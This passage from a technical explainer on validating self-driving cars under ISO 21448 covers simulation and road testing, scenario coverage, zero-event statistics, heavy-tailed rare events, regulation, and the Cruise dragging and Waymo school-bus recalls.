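The sample is small, and it favours the humans because the researchers excluded crashes and distracted drivers. They point out, however, that only 3 of the 685 events they started from were crashes, and they suspect that the drivers, two-thirds of whom were under 35, were average or worse. Even so, the first model's three collisions are enough to show that it does not always match ordinary drivers, let alone especially careful ones.

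*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. This seems more realistic, since some attentive drivers would avoid a collision at the 16 m gap in the example above and others would not. The regulator would then have to decide at what probability a collision counts as preventable.

### Simulation, test track and road

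A million cut-in tests lasting 10 seconds each would take 116 days on one computer running in real time, or just over a day on a hundred computers. They would take nine and a half years on a test track at five minutes per test. Developers therefore run most variations in simulation and a selection on the track. The table draws on a comparison in a 2019 presentation by Paul Spence.

| | Simulation | Test track | Public road |
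|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's knowledge of the surroundings | Complete | Good for the planned objects and movements | Limited |
| Movement of the car | Calculated from a model | Real | Real |
| Evidence about sensors | Limited | Real, in conditions the tester can create | Real, in whatever conditions occur |
| Unplanned events | Only those the software can produce | Few | Many |

ISO notes that a complete and objective description of a scene exists only in simulation. On the road, the developer knows the surroundings only from sensor data, which may be wrong.

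Road tests can still target known weaknesses. ISO's 2019 annex suggests driving in Las Vegas at night for its many light sources and in Seoul at rush hour for its traffic. It also suggests telling drivers that they are testing the car's sound system, presumably so that they drive normally. Road driving also provides statistical evidence about unidentified scenarios, but clause 11 covers that use.

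ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, an industry association's assessment of a draft of the standard, finds that the draft gives no details on how to combine the three kinds of test. ISO (2022) published a companion standard, ISO 34502, with separate steps for deriving concrete scenarios, allocating them and running the tests. A sensible allocation might be to run all 1,000 cut-ins in simulation, then repeat those with gaps close to 17.2 m on the track, because a small error in the simulator could reverse their results.

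### Checking the simulator

A simulated pass is useful only if the real car would also have passed. This is fairly easy to check for the car's movement. The developer can brake from the same speed on a track and in the simulator and compare the stopping distances.

Sensors are hard to simulate because the simulator has to reproduce their errors as well as the world around them. A developer can stage a scenario on a track, measure every object's position independently, and rebuild the scenario in the simulator. The developer then compares the raw sensor signals from the track and the simulation, then the detected objects, then the car's behaviour. Matching behaviour alone is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because a simulated car may brake at the right point even if its radar model is wrong.

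The simulated camera's errors also need to match the real camera's in timing, not just in average rate. If the real camera's misses come in long runs and the simulated camera's misses are independent, the simulator will almost never reproduce the dangerous runs.

Developers can insert errors directly, for example by adding a ghost vehicle to the radar output, instead of simulating the physics. ISO's 2019 edition allows this but requires developers to explain why the inserted errors represent the real phenomenon. For a car whose radar makes it brake at metal bridges, the annex suggests repeated drives across such bridges and a track setup that imitates them. The developer could build the error model from some of those drives and check it against the rest. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, a guide from the Japanese car makers' association (JAMA), has an annex on models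 of such disturbances and scenarios for evaluating them.

Sensors also vary between cars. ISO recommends testing cameras across their expected range of focus and radars with different antenna sensitivities, because a simulator matched to one good camera may overestimate the performance of a slightly blurred one. Likewise, checking a simulator against dry roads provides little evidence that it simulates snow accurately. The simulator also omits any effect its designers did not know about, so it is better at exploring known scenarios than at revealing unknown sensor properties.

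### Three kinds of coverage

Suppose a developer runs all 1,000 cut-in tests on a simulated motorway, in daylight and dry weather. The developer could report at least three different figures for coverage:

- **Parameters:** 100%, because the tests include every point on the grid.
- **Operational design domain:** 7%, if the domain contains five kinds of weather and three light conditions, since the tests cover 1 of the 15 combinations.
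- **Recorded traffic:** 6%, if 600 of 10,000 situations recorded by the fleet were cut-ins.

All three are correct, so a coverage figure means little without the list of scenarios it is based on. Even 100% coverage doesn't show what the list omits. A developer whose list contained pedestrians only at crosswalks could test every entry without testing for a pedestrian crossing elsewhere, as the woman killed in Tempe was.

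Recorded traffic can include events that nobody thought of in advance, but someone still has to decide how to describe them. Reichenbächer and colleagues focus on the movements of road users and give each vehicle one lateral and one longitudinal action at a time. Ice falling from a truck is neither kind of action, so their description would probably omit it even if a camera had recorded it.

A developer can test a list of scenarios by comparing it with a source that was not used to create it. JAMA, for example, checks the coverage of its traffic scenarios against Japanese accident data. This can reveal missing scenarios, although the records mostly cover crashes by human drivers and may contain few cases of a car braking for a road sign. However, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found no validation of coverage in work that used inductive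 or deductive methods to identify dangerous scenarios.

### Whether scenario generators meet the standard

Since engineers cannot write millions of tests by hand, researchers have developed many programs to generate them. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed this work against two requirements they derived from ISO 21448. Generated scenarios should represent the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and they should help reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. The search found 892 articles, of which 159 remained after they removed duplicates and unsuitable work. They counted each article as one approach and identified five techniques.

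| Technique | How it produces scenarios | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Reconstructs or varies real events | Depends on what the data contain |
| Optimisation | Searches for the most dangerous values | May settle on one bad case and miss others |
| Combinational | Combines building blocks systematically | Does not specifically seek danger |
| Expert-based | An engineer sets the values | Too slow for large numbers of tests |
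| Random | Draws values at random | Unsystematic |

Data-driven generation was the most common approach, and very few approaches were random. Optimisation mostly varied the movements of other road users rather than roads or weather. Every automated approach that covered all the layers of a scenario lacked some relevant element, such as gravel, snow, motorcycles, yellow lane markings or a broken bulb in a traffic light. The reviewers concluded that existing techniques do not produce scenarios that comply with the standard.

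This verdict depends partly on a strict reading. Birkemeyer and colleagues judged completeness against the real world, but they accept that covering a limited domain is possible. Clause 9 requires sufficient rather than complete coverage. Their second requirement concerns the number of hazardous scenarios, not their combined risk. Their complaint that ISO provides no measure of sufficient coverage is harder to answer.

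They recommend combining techniques and developing a measure of test quality that does not depend on the test generator. One candidate is mutation testing, in which developers insert errors into the driving software and count how many the tests catch. This would show when a large set of tests is ineffective, but only for the kinds of error that developers thought to insert.

### New values and new kinds of scenario

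An optimiser given the three cut-in parameters might find that the car crashes at a gap of 17.1 m and a lateral speed of 1 m/s. Birkemeyer and colleagues would allow this to count as an unknown scenario, even though the type of scenario was already known. The same optimiser could not find a scenario in which a ladder falls off a van, because no combination of its parameter values describes a ladder.

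A combinational generator with separate blocks for rain, roadworks and a vehicle cutting in can combine all three even if nobody has considered them together, and the result may well be an unexpected hazard. However, the generator cannot create new blocks. To find a new kind of scenario, a developer needs another source, such as police reports, field data or an engineer's imagination, and then has to add the missing objects and actions to the simulator.

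*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) makes the combinations more systematic by crossing the conditions of the operational design domain with 21 driving behaviours. This creates families of scenarios, each with pass and fail criteria that developers can trace to another standard. The paper also proposes a score for how many behaviours the tests cover. This partly provides the measure requested in the 2023 review, but the score and the scenario generator rely on the same 21 behaviours, so failing to test a scenario that requires a 22nd would not lower the score. The paper also proposes labelling fleet recordings with the same behaviours to see which ones the cars have exercised, but leaves this for future work. Segments that fit none of the 21 labels might then be the most useful to examine.

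A language model prompted to generate scenarios isn't limited to a fixed list of parameters, so it could produce one with the falling ladder. An engineer would still have to judge whether the scenario was realistic and build a simulated ladder that reflects radar and light as a real one does.

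## Estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has identified

Some dangerous scenarios will still be missing from the list when the tests end, whatever generator a developer uses. Clause 11 of ISO 21448 deals with these. Its objective, as quoted by Reichenbächer and colleagues, is to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence".

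A developer can't evaluate an unknown scenario individually but can measure how often unknown scenarios cause problems overall, because test cars on ordinary roads encounter them as often as they naturally occur. If test cars brake unnecessarily ten times in 50,000 hours of driving, the rate is about once every 5,000 hours, even if engineers can't explain any of the ten events. The count also includes events caused by scenarios the developer already knew about, so it tends to overestimate the rate for unknown scenarios alone.

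ISO's suggested methods include exploring real traffic, testing a fleet over a long period, and varying the parameters of scenarios systematically or at random. Varying parameters can reveal new scenarios, but the developer needs real-world exposure to estimate how often they occur, because engineers choose how often each value comes up in the tests.

### The zero-event rule

Before release, a developer hopes to see no hazardous events in testing and needs to know how long testing must continue without one. ISO's annex calculates this with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate.

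If the rate is R per hour and a test of t hours is divided into n short, equal intervals, the probability of an event in each interval is about Rt/n. The probability of no event in the whole test is then about (1 − Rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−Rt) as the intervals get shorter.

Now let R be the highest tolerable rate. The developer wants a test that a car this bad, or worse, would rarely pass. For a confidence level C, the car's chance of passing must be at most 1 − C:

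e^(−Rt) ≤ 1 − C

Solving for t gives the minimum length of the test:

t = −ln(1 − C) / R

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the cars have to drive about three times the tolerable average interval between events without a single event. The earlier emergency braking example gave a limit of one unnecessary braking in 5.3 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 16 million miles without braking unnecessarily to support that limit.

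Deaths are much rarer. If the limit is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the US average, the rule gives

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. The distance a developer must drive therefore rose from 252 million to 272 million miles, an increase of about 20 million, because the roads became safer. Strictly, the rule applies to fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people.

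In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They considered this impossible before release and said that test driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence. A fleet of 200 cars averaging 30 mph for 12 hours every day, for example, would need more than ten years to cover 275 million miles.

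### What a clean record proves

ISO 21448 does not require a particular confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its annex uses 67%, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 102 million. At that level, a car exactly at the limit would pass one time in three. At 99%, the distance is 423 million miles, about 4.2 times as far as at 67%, though the Darmstadt team gives a factor of 4.6.

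A strict test also fails many good cars. A developer can fail fewer of them by running a longer test that allows a few events. The table uses the limit of 1.09 per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, so a car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing in every row.

| Events allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
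| 0 | 275 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 435 million | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 711 million | 46% | 99% |

A car that causes half as many fatal crashes as the limit allows will therefore usually fail the shortest test. To have a 95% chance of passing, a car would have to be about 58 times as safe as the limit requires.

The developer has to choose the row in advance. Suppose a team plans for zero events, sees one, and then extends the test to 435 million miles under the row that allows one event. For a car exactly at the limit, the extension raises the probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Repeating the whole test up to ten times raises the probability of passing at least once to 40%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore treat an event during a zero-event test as a failure. If the event is severe enough, the developer has to modify the car and start again.

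A pass at 95% confidence means that a car at or above the limit would rarely pass, not that there is a 95% probability that the car is safe enough. To calculate that probability, the developer needs Bayesian statistics, which start with a prior, a description of how plausible each possible rate was before the test. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, the required distance is the same 275 million miles. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the distance to about 176 million miles. Because the choice of prior affects the result so strongly, the Darmstadt team recommends the first one until there is an accepted standard method for building earlier knowledge into a prior.

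### Testing for the behaviour instead of the harm

Most hazardous behaviour hurts nobody, so it is much more frequent than harm and takes less driving to measure. ISO's annex uses this to shorten the test. It splits the tolerable rate of harm, A_H, into four factors:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. For unnecessary braking, the other factors could have these invented values:

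- P(E|HB) = 0.05, the chance that the car is in a situation where the braking can do harm, such as having another vehicle close behind;
- P(C|E) = 0.1, the chance that nobody can then control the situation;
- P(S|C) = 0.01, the chance that the resulting collision is severe enough to count.

If the limit for severe harm is 10⁻⁸ per hour, testing it directly at 95% confidence takes 300 million hours. But the three probabilities multiply to 0.00005, so only one unnecessary braking in 20,000 causes severe harm. The car can therefore brake unnecessarily once in 5,000 hours (2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour) and still meet the limit, and testing for that rate takes only 15,000 hours. A hundred cars could finish the test in 19 eight-hour days.

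The reduction in test hours depends entirely on the three probabilities. If another vehicle is close behind half the time, the exposure is 0.5 and the developer needs 150,000 hours. A developer that stopped after 15,000 hours would have shown only that severe harm occurs at most once in 10 million hours, which is ten times the limit. Smaller errors also multiply, so if all three probabilities are twice as high as the developer assumed, the test is eight times too short.

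The annex treats these probabilities as known from field data. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Lina Putze and colleagues object to this assumption and to two other features of the formula.

They point out that some of the probabilities lack necessary conditions. The last factor, for example, should be P(S|C,E,HB), the chance of severe harm given all the preceding events. Suppose 1% of all rear-end collisions are severe, but most of those collisions happen at low speed in cities. If the car mainly brakes unnecessarily under motorway bridges, 10% of the resulting collisions might be severe, and the test would have to be ten times as long.

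The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, but several can cause the same harm. If there are four, the developer could give each a quarter of the allowance. Each would then need 60,000 hours of driving without an event, but the same hours could count for all four.

They object to the field data because the probabilities depend on the car, so a figure from an earlier model or from human drivers may be wrong for the new one. The developer therefore needs to validate each probability, or at least give a reason for not doing so.

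Putze and colleagues propose replacing the formula with the inequality used above for the ice falling from a truck. The inequality includes the conditions missing from the formula and adds up a term for every combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event that leads to the harm. But the developer has to find an upper limit for every term, and the uncertainties accumulate. If two estimates each have 95% confidence, ISO's method guarantees only 90% for the result. Four estimates would each need 98.75% to guarantee 95% overall. Putze and colleagues leave open how to obtain all these probabilities.

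For clause 11, their inequality has the further drawback of assuming that harm comes only from combinations the developer has identified, so it leaves out unknown scenarios. ISO's cruder formula includes them, because any unnecessary braking during a field test adds to R_HB, whatever triggered it. But the developer must also estimate the formula's other factors for those unknown triggers, and has little basis for doing so. A practical compromise would be to use the inequality for known causes and reserve part of the allowance for events that nobody can explain.

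### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing test driving. The supplier Continental, which would presumably benefit from shorter tests, funded the work and employs two of the six authors.

| Approach | How it would save driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the harm | Test for the behaviour, as in ISO's formula | The factors may depend on each other |
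| Splitting the behaviour | Test for a more frequent event that precedes it | Figures from an older car may not apply |
| Redundancy | Test each independent channel to a looser limit | The channels may share a weakness |
| Lower certainty | Accept less confidence or a smaller safety margin | The car is no safer than before |
| Sequential testing | Evaluate the results continuously | Short tests reject most good cars |
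| Bayesian statistics | Count earlier knowledge as evidence | No standard method turns that knowledge into a prior |
| High-yield routes | Drive where problems are more likely | No proven method converts the result to normal driving |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolate from events that nearly happened | The result depends on how engineers measure "nearly" |
| Virtual field test | Adapt old recordings to a new car | Different sensors would have recorded different data |
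| Scenario-based testing | Replace driving with selected scenarios | Nobody has set an accepted threshold for coverage |

The team concluded that every approach had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace field testing. It calls its ratings subjective, but the calculations behind several of them support this conclusion.

Splitting a behaviour into steps and testing each one separately does not always save testing time. Before a car brakes unnecessarily, its software has to predict a collision that will not happen. Most of these false predictions are too brief to trigger the brakes. Suppose at most 1 in 100 does. To keep unnecessary braking below once in 5,000 hours, the developer then has to show only that false predictions occur less than once in 50 hours, which takes 150 hours of testing without one. But the developer also has to support the figure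 of 1 in 100, which takes about 300 false predictions without any braking. If one occurs every 50 hours, collecting 300 takes 15,000 hours, as long as testing for unnecessary braking directly.

The approach saves driving only if the developer can get the 300 predictions from another source, such as recordings from an older car. The developer then has to show that false predictions in the old recordings resemble those in the new car, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to show this.

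Redundancy has a similar problem. Suppose a car may miss at most one obstacle in a million. Testing this directly takes 3 million obstacles without a miss. If two independent channels can each detect the obstacle, each may miss 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 obstacles per channel are enough. But if fog blinds both channels for 1 in 10,000 obstacles, the car misses about a hundred times the allowed number, and a test with 3,000 obstacles would probably not reveal it. To rule out such a shared weakness by testing alone, the developer would again need 3 million obstacles.

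In sequential testing, the developer checks after each stretch of driving whether the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the car. The test can continue after an event without raising the error rate, but it rarely shortens the minimum distance. At 99% confidence, the most common version has a shorter minimum distance than the zero-event rule only if the developer tolerates a more than 92% chance of rejecting a car that meets the stricter standard used in the test.

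Extreme value analysis looks more promising. Engineers record how close the car came to a collision in ordinary traffic, fit a curve to the closest cases, and extend it to estimate how often a collision would occur. Åsljung and colleagues got results consistent with accident statistics from much less driving than a conventional test requires, but the results were sensitive to how they measured closeness to a collision. Extending the curve makes sense only if collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. For example, data from thousands of uneventful trips behind trucks may contain no sign that a sheet of ice could fall from one.

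A car that mistakes metal bridges for obstacles could be tested on a high-yield route with ten times as many bridges as normal, and the developer would then divide the number of events by ten. This correction works only for causes the developer has identified, because nobody can say whether the route made an unknown cause more or less common. Developers can safely shorten testing only by leaving out roads where the system is certain to be inactive.

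Industry may accept less test driving than the calculations require. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, as suggesting that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. If developers calculated the distance for higher levels of automation the same way as for Level 2, it would be too long to drive in practice.

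### A hundred kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

A car may not become steadily safer as the fleet drives, even though developers repair the causes of the hazardous events they count. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy* to show why.

To use smaller numbers than his, suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every 10,000 miles in each of two worlds. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once per billion miles. In both worlds, the developer successfully fixes each kind as soon as it appears.

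If a particular kind of scenario occurs at an average rate of r per mile, the chance that it has not yet appeared after m miles is e^(−rm). After 3 million miles, this chance is 5% for a kind that occurs once per million miles on average, and 99.7% for a kind that occurs once per billion miles.

| Test miles | Miles between surprises, 100 kinds | Miles between surprises, 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
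| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 200,000 | 10,030 |
| 30 million | Almost certainly none left | 10,300 |
| 300 million | Almost certainly none left | 13,500 |
| 3 billion | Almost certainly none left | 200,000 |

After 3 million miles, the rate of surprises in the first world has fallen from 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. In the second world the rate has hardly changed, even though engineers there have repaired about 300 kinds of surprise, compared with 95 in the first.

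In Koopman's example, a fleet drives a billion test miles and encounters a surprise every million miles on average. If there are 100 equally likely kinds of surprise, the fleet encounters each about ten times. If there are 100,000, it encounters only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

Some real surprises are more common than others. A few kinds probably account for many of the early events, so repairs bring quick progress at first and much slower progress later. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its rare events are so numerous that together they still matter. Koopman described the real world this way in 2018, but with a question mark, and his two worlds do not establish which one real traffic resembles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* takes the cautious position that developers cannot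 ignore the chance that substantial risk will remain after deployment.

One reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary things can combine in many ways. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. The training data may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but too few of these combinations. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) similarly attributes the long-tail problem to the rarity of safety-critical events in an environment with very many variables.

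The assumption that every repair works is also optimistic. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct, but says the cause is not yet clear. Even a repair that passes its tests may fix only the cases tested. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes the "pesticide paradox", in which software debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

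The zero-event rule still holds when the tail is heavy, because it puts an upper limit on the total rate of events however many kinds there are. A car from the second world would keep failing the test. The developer could measure the risk accurately and still have no practical way to reduce it by fixing one kind of event at a time. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) therefore argues that cars will need to detect that something is unfamiliar and stay safe without knowing what it is.

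Robotaxi companies partly do this with remote assistants, who help when the car's confidence is low. Koopman considers them essential for now, but they can help only if the car detects that it needs help, and learned components tend to be overconfident in these situations. The assistant also needs enough time and information to understand what is happening, and can still make a mistake that the car cannot correct.

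### How many of the next surprises will be new

A developer can estimate which of the two worlds a car is in from the surprises seen so far. The method comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If a team has recorded N surprises, and N₁ of their kinds have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is

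N₁ / N

Kinds of scenario seen only once are barely more common than those never seen. If most recorded sightings are of kinds seen only once, many more kinds probably remain unseen.

In both imaginary worlds, a fleet that drove 3 million miles without any repairs would record about 300 surprises. With 100 kinds, about 15 would have appeared exactly once, so the estimated share of surprises that come from unseen kinds is 15/300 = 5%. With 100,000 kinds, about 299 would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate is 99.7%. Both estimates match the true shares. Dividing N₁ by the miles driven gives the rate of new kinds per mile. In the first world, this is 15 in 3 million miles, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, the same figure as after all the repairs.

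The calculation depends on seeing the same kind of triggering condition more than once, and repairs prevent that. If a team fixes each kind immediately, it will see every kind only once, and the estimate will be 100% in either case. The team can avoid this by continuing to record each triggering condition after the repair, or by running the old software on the new recordings where the car's own actions would not change the result.

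The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides surprises into kinds. If it separates misread stop signs on poles, on buses, in workers' hands and on T-shirts, more kinds will have a single entry and the estimate will be higher than if it files them all under one heading. Two teams could therefore get very different estimates from the same record. The method also includes only the surprises that somebody noticed, and it doesn't account for severity. An estimate of 5% may be reassuring if the unseen kinds cause unnecessary braking, but not if they kill people.

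A method by Hauer and colleagues, described in the Darmstadt review, assumes a frequency for a type of scenario and calculates the chance that a set of driving data does not yet contain it. Developers can use this to estimate how much data to collect to find types above a chosen frequency, but not to estimate the combined risk from all the rarer types.

### What the zero-event rule takes for granted

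The zero-event rule gives the right answer only if the test driving resembles customers' driving. Suppose a car brakes unnecessarily once in 100,000 hours on dry roads but once in 100 hours in snow, and customers drive in snow 5% of the time. On average, the car brakes unnecessarily about once in 2,000 hours of customer driving, two and a half times the limit of once in 5,000. It still has an 86% chance of passing a 15,000-hour test on dry roads.

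Clause 11 requires the tests as a whole to be representative of the possible scenarios. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, think only data from customers' vehicles can show what is representative. A developer can also divide the testing among weather conditions, road types and times of day in the expected proportions, but this does not work for a condition nobody thought to include.

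The estimate also holds only if conditions stay the same after the test. Traffic changes as new kinds of vehicle appear and people adapt to robotaxis. Koopman lists local events that a car may not have trained on, such as Halloween, road races and the first day of school. If a fleet takes ten years to collect its miles, the earliest ones may no longer represent current road conditions.

The estimate also holds only if the software stays the same. If a fleet drives a million miles a month and its developer updates the driving software monthly, the miles on each version can support an upper limit of only about three events per million miles, even if no events occur. That limit is 275 times the fatality rate calculated above. To combine the miles from all versions, the developer would need evidence that the updates did not make the car worse. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes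 to a system can significantly change its behaviour. If only the software changes, the developer can replay old sensor recordings through the new version, provided the replay is valid. A service that depends on remote assistants would also need to keep their number and training much the same, because the test measured the car and its assistants together.

Finally, the events have to be independent. Koopman and colleagues point out that some failures are neither random nor independent, and cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions. Suppose a fleet brakes unnecessarily once in 5,000 hours on average, but always in bursts of ten, on rare days of freezing fog. The bursts are 50,000 hours apart on average, so the fleet has a 74% chance of completing a 15,000-hour test without an event, compared with 5% under the zero-event rule. To restore 95% confidence,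 the developer would have to count each burst as one event and drive for 150,000 hours.

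## Deciding on release and monitoring the fleet

Clause 12 of ISO 21448 covers the decision whether to allow the vehicle on the road, which comes after the developer has estimated the risk from known and unknown scenarios. A reviewer checks the results of all the earlier work and recommends releasing the function, releasing it under conditions, or rejecting it. Clause 13 covers the period after release, when customers' vehicles start to encounter scenarios that the tests missed.

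The case for release has to connect evidence that different teams produced. For the emergency braking system in the earlier examples, the developer might argue that the car handles every known scenario acceptably, that the latest repair did not undo older ones, and that 16 million miles without unnecessary braking indicate that the risk from unknown scenarios is below the limit. The argument could fail even if each statement were true, for example if the fleet drove most of those miles before the latest repair.

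A reviewer would have good reason to reject a car if it missed a validation target, if it has no safe way to stop when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, or if a known scenario still puts some group of road users at unreasonable risk, even if the average risk is low. Conditional release makes sense when a restriction can close a gap. For example, a developer with little evidence about snow could start in Phoenix, where snow is rare.

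After release, the developer has to watch for hazards and triggering conditions that the analysis missed. A car that misjudges a situation may record nothing unusual in its logs, so the developer also needs reports from people outside the company, such as police officers and other drivers.

ISO 21448 gives no outside authority a role in deciding on release or monitoring the fleet. Unless the law requires an outside authority to be involved, the reviewer may work for the company that wants to sell the car.

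### Where the law relies on this work

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a manufacturer to show that its system is free of unreasonable risk. The system's assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 forerunner of the current standard. The manufacturer must also monitor incidents once the cars are on the road and report critical ones to the approval authority. Germany's 2022 ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles also names the standard. Both regulations require an authority to approve the vehicle, even if the manufacturer says it complies.

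On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted much broader rules for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a parallel text that other countries, such as the United States, can build into their own law. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system covering a vehicle's whole life and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as well as monitoring and reporting after deployment.

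The rules centre on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that the draft does not prescribe a single clear-cut performance figure. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

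This is close to how ISO 21448 works, and it has the same drawback. An authority has to judge an argument instead of reading off a result, so two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

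In June 2026 the British government published a draft of its own threshold, the Statement of Safety Principles. The consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says officials will use the principles to decide whether a self-driving vehicle can be authorised for public roads. The ten principles aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) says the statement will also inform how the government assesses the fleet over time. The government saw no need for separate principles on explainability or cyber resilience.

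The government's press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) confirms that this standard is higher than that of the average human driver. A fleet that crashes less often than the average driver could therefore still fail to meet it in Britain.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

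In its recall filing, Cruise explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to get out of traffic after a side impact. The designers had included this fallback to lower the risk after a crash. It would have been sensible after most collisions, but it was dangerous with a person under the car.

Cruise estimated that, without a repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. If the estimate is right, driving that far had only a 5% to 39% chance of revealing the problem. Analysis on paper was more likely to reveal it, because an engineer who applied the guide word "wrong" to the pull-over command would have had to ask when the car should stay where it is.

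Unlike the collision, the dragging was not obvious at once. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report. Regulators depend on what a company discloses to monitor its fleet, and Cruise had left out the most important fact, the dragging.

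Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, about five weeks after the crash, and changed the software so that the car would remain stationary after such a collision. A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and an update, and doesn't require a garage visit. Nobody knows whether the repair would have worked in service, because Cruise had already stopped all driverless operations and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

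### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to stop, but it did not know how a software update would interact with another of its rules.

Waymo gives its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. In ISO 21448's terms, the update moved this scenario from area 1 (known safe) to area 3 (unknown unsafe).

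| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
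| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant's mistake |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 9 November | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

The repair took eight weeks from the first known event to the last installation. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time.

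Waymo says its field monitoring found the first event. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a car that had driven around a bus in Atlanta on the day of that event (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because the fleet had driven so far, the agency thought it highly likely that there had been earlier incidents.

The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, was the most persistent monitor and had documented 19 violations by late November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo wrote to reassure it about the software. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts the count at 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before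 the August release, that release cannot have been the only cause.
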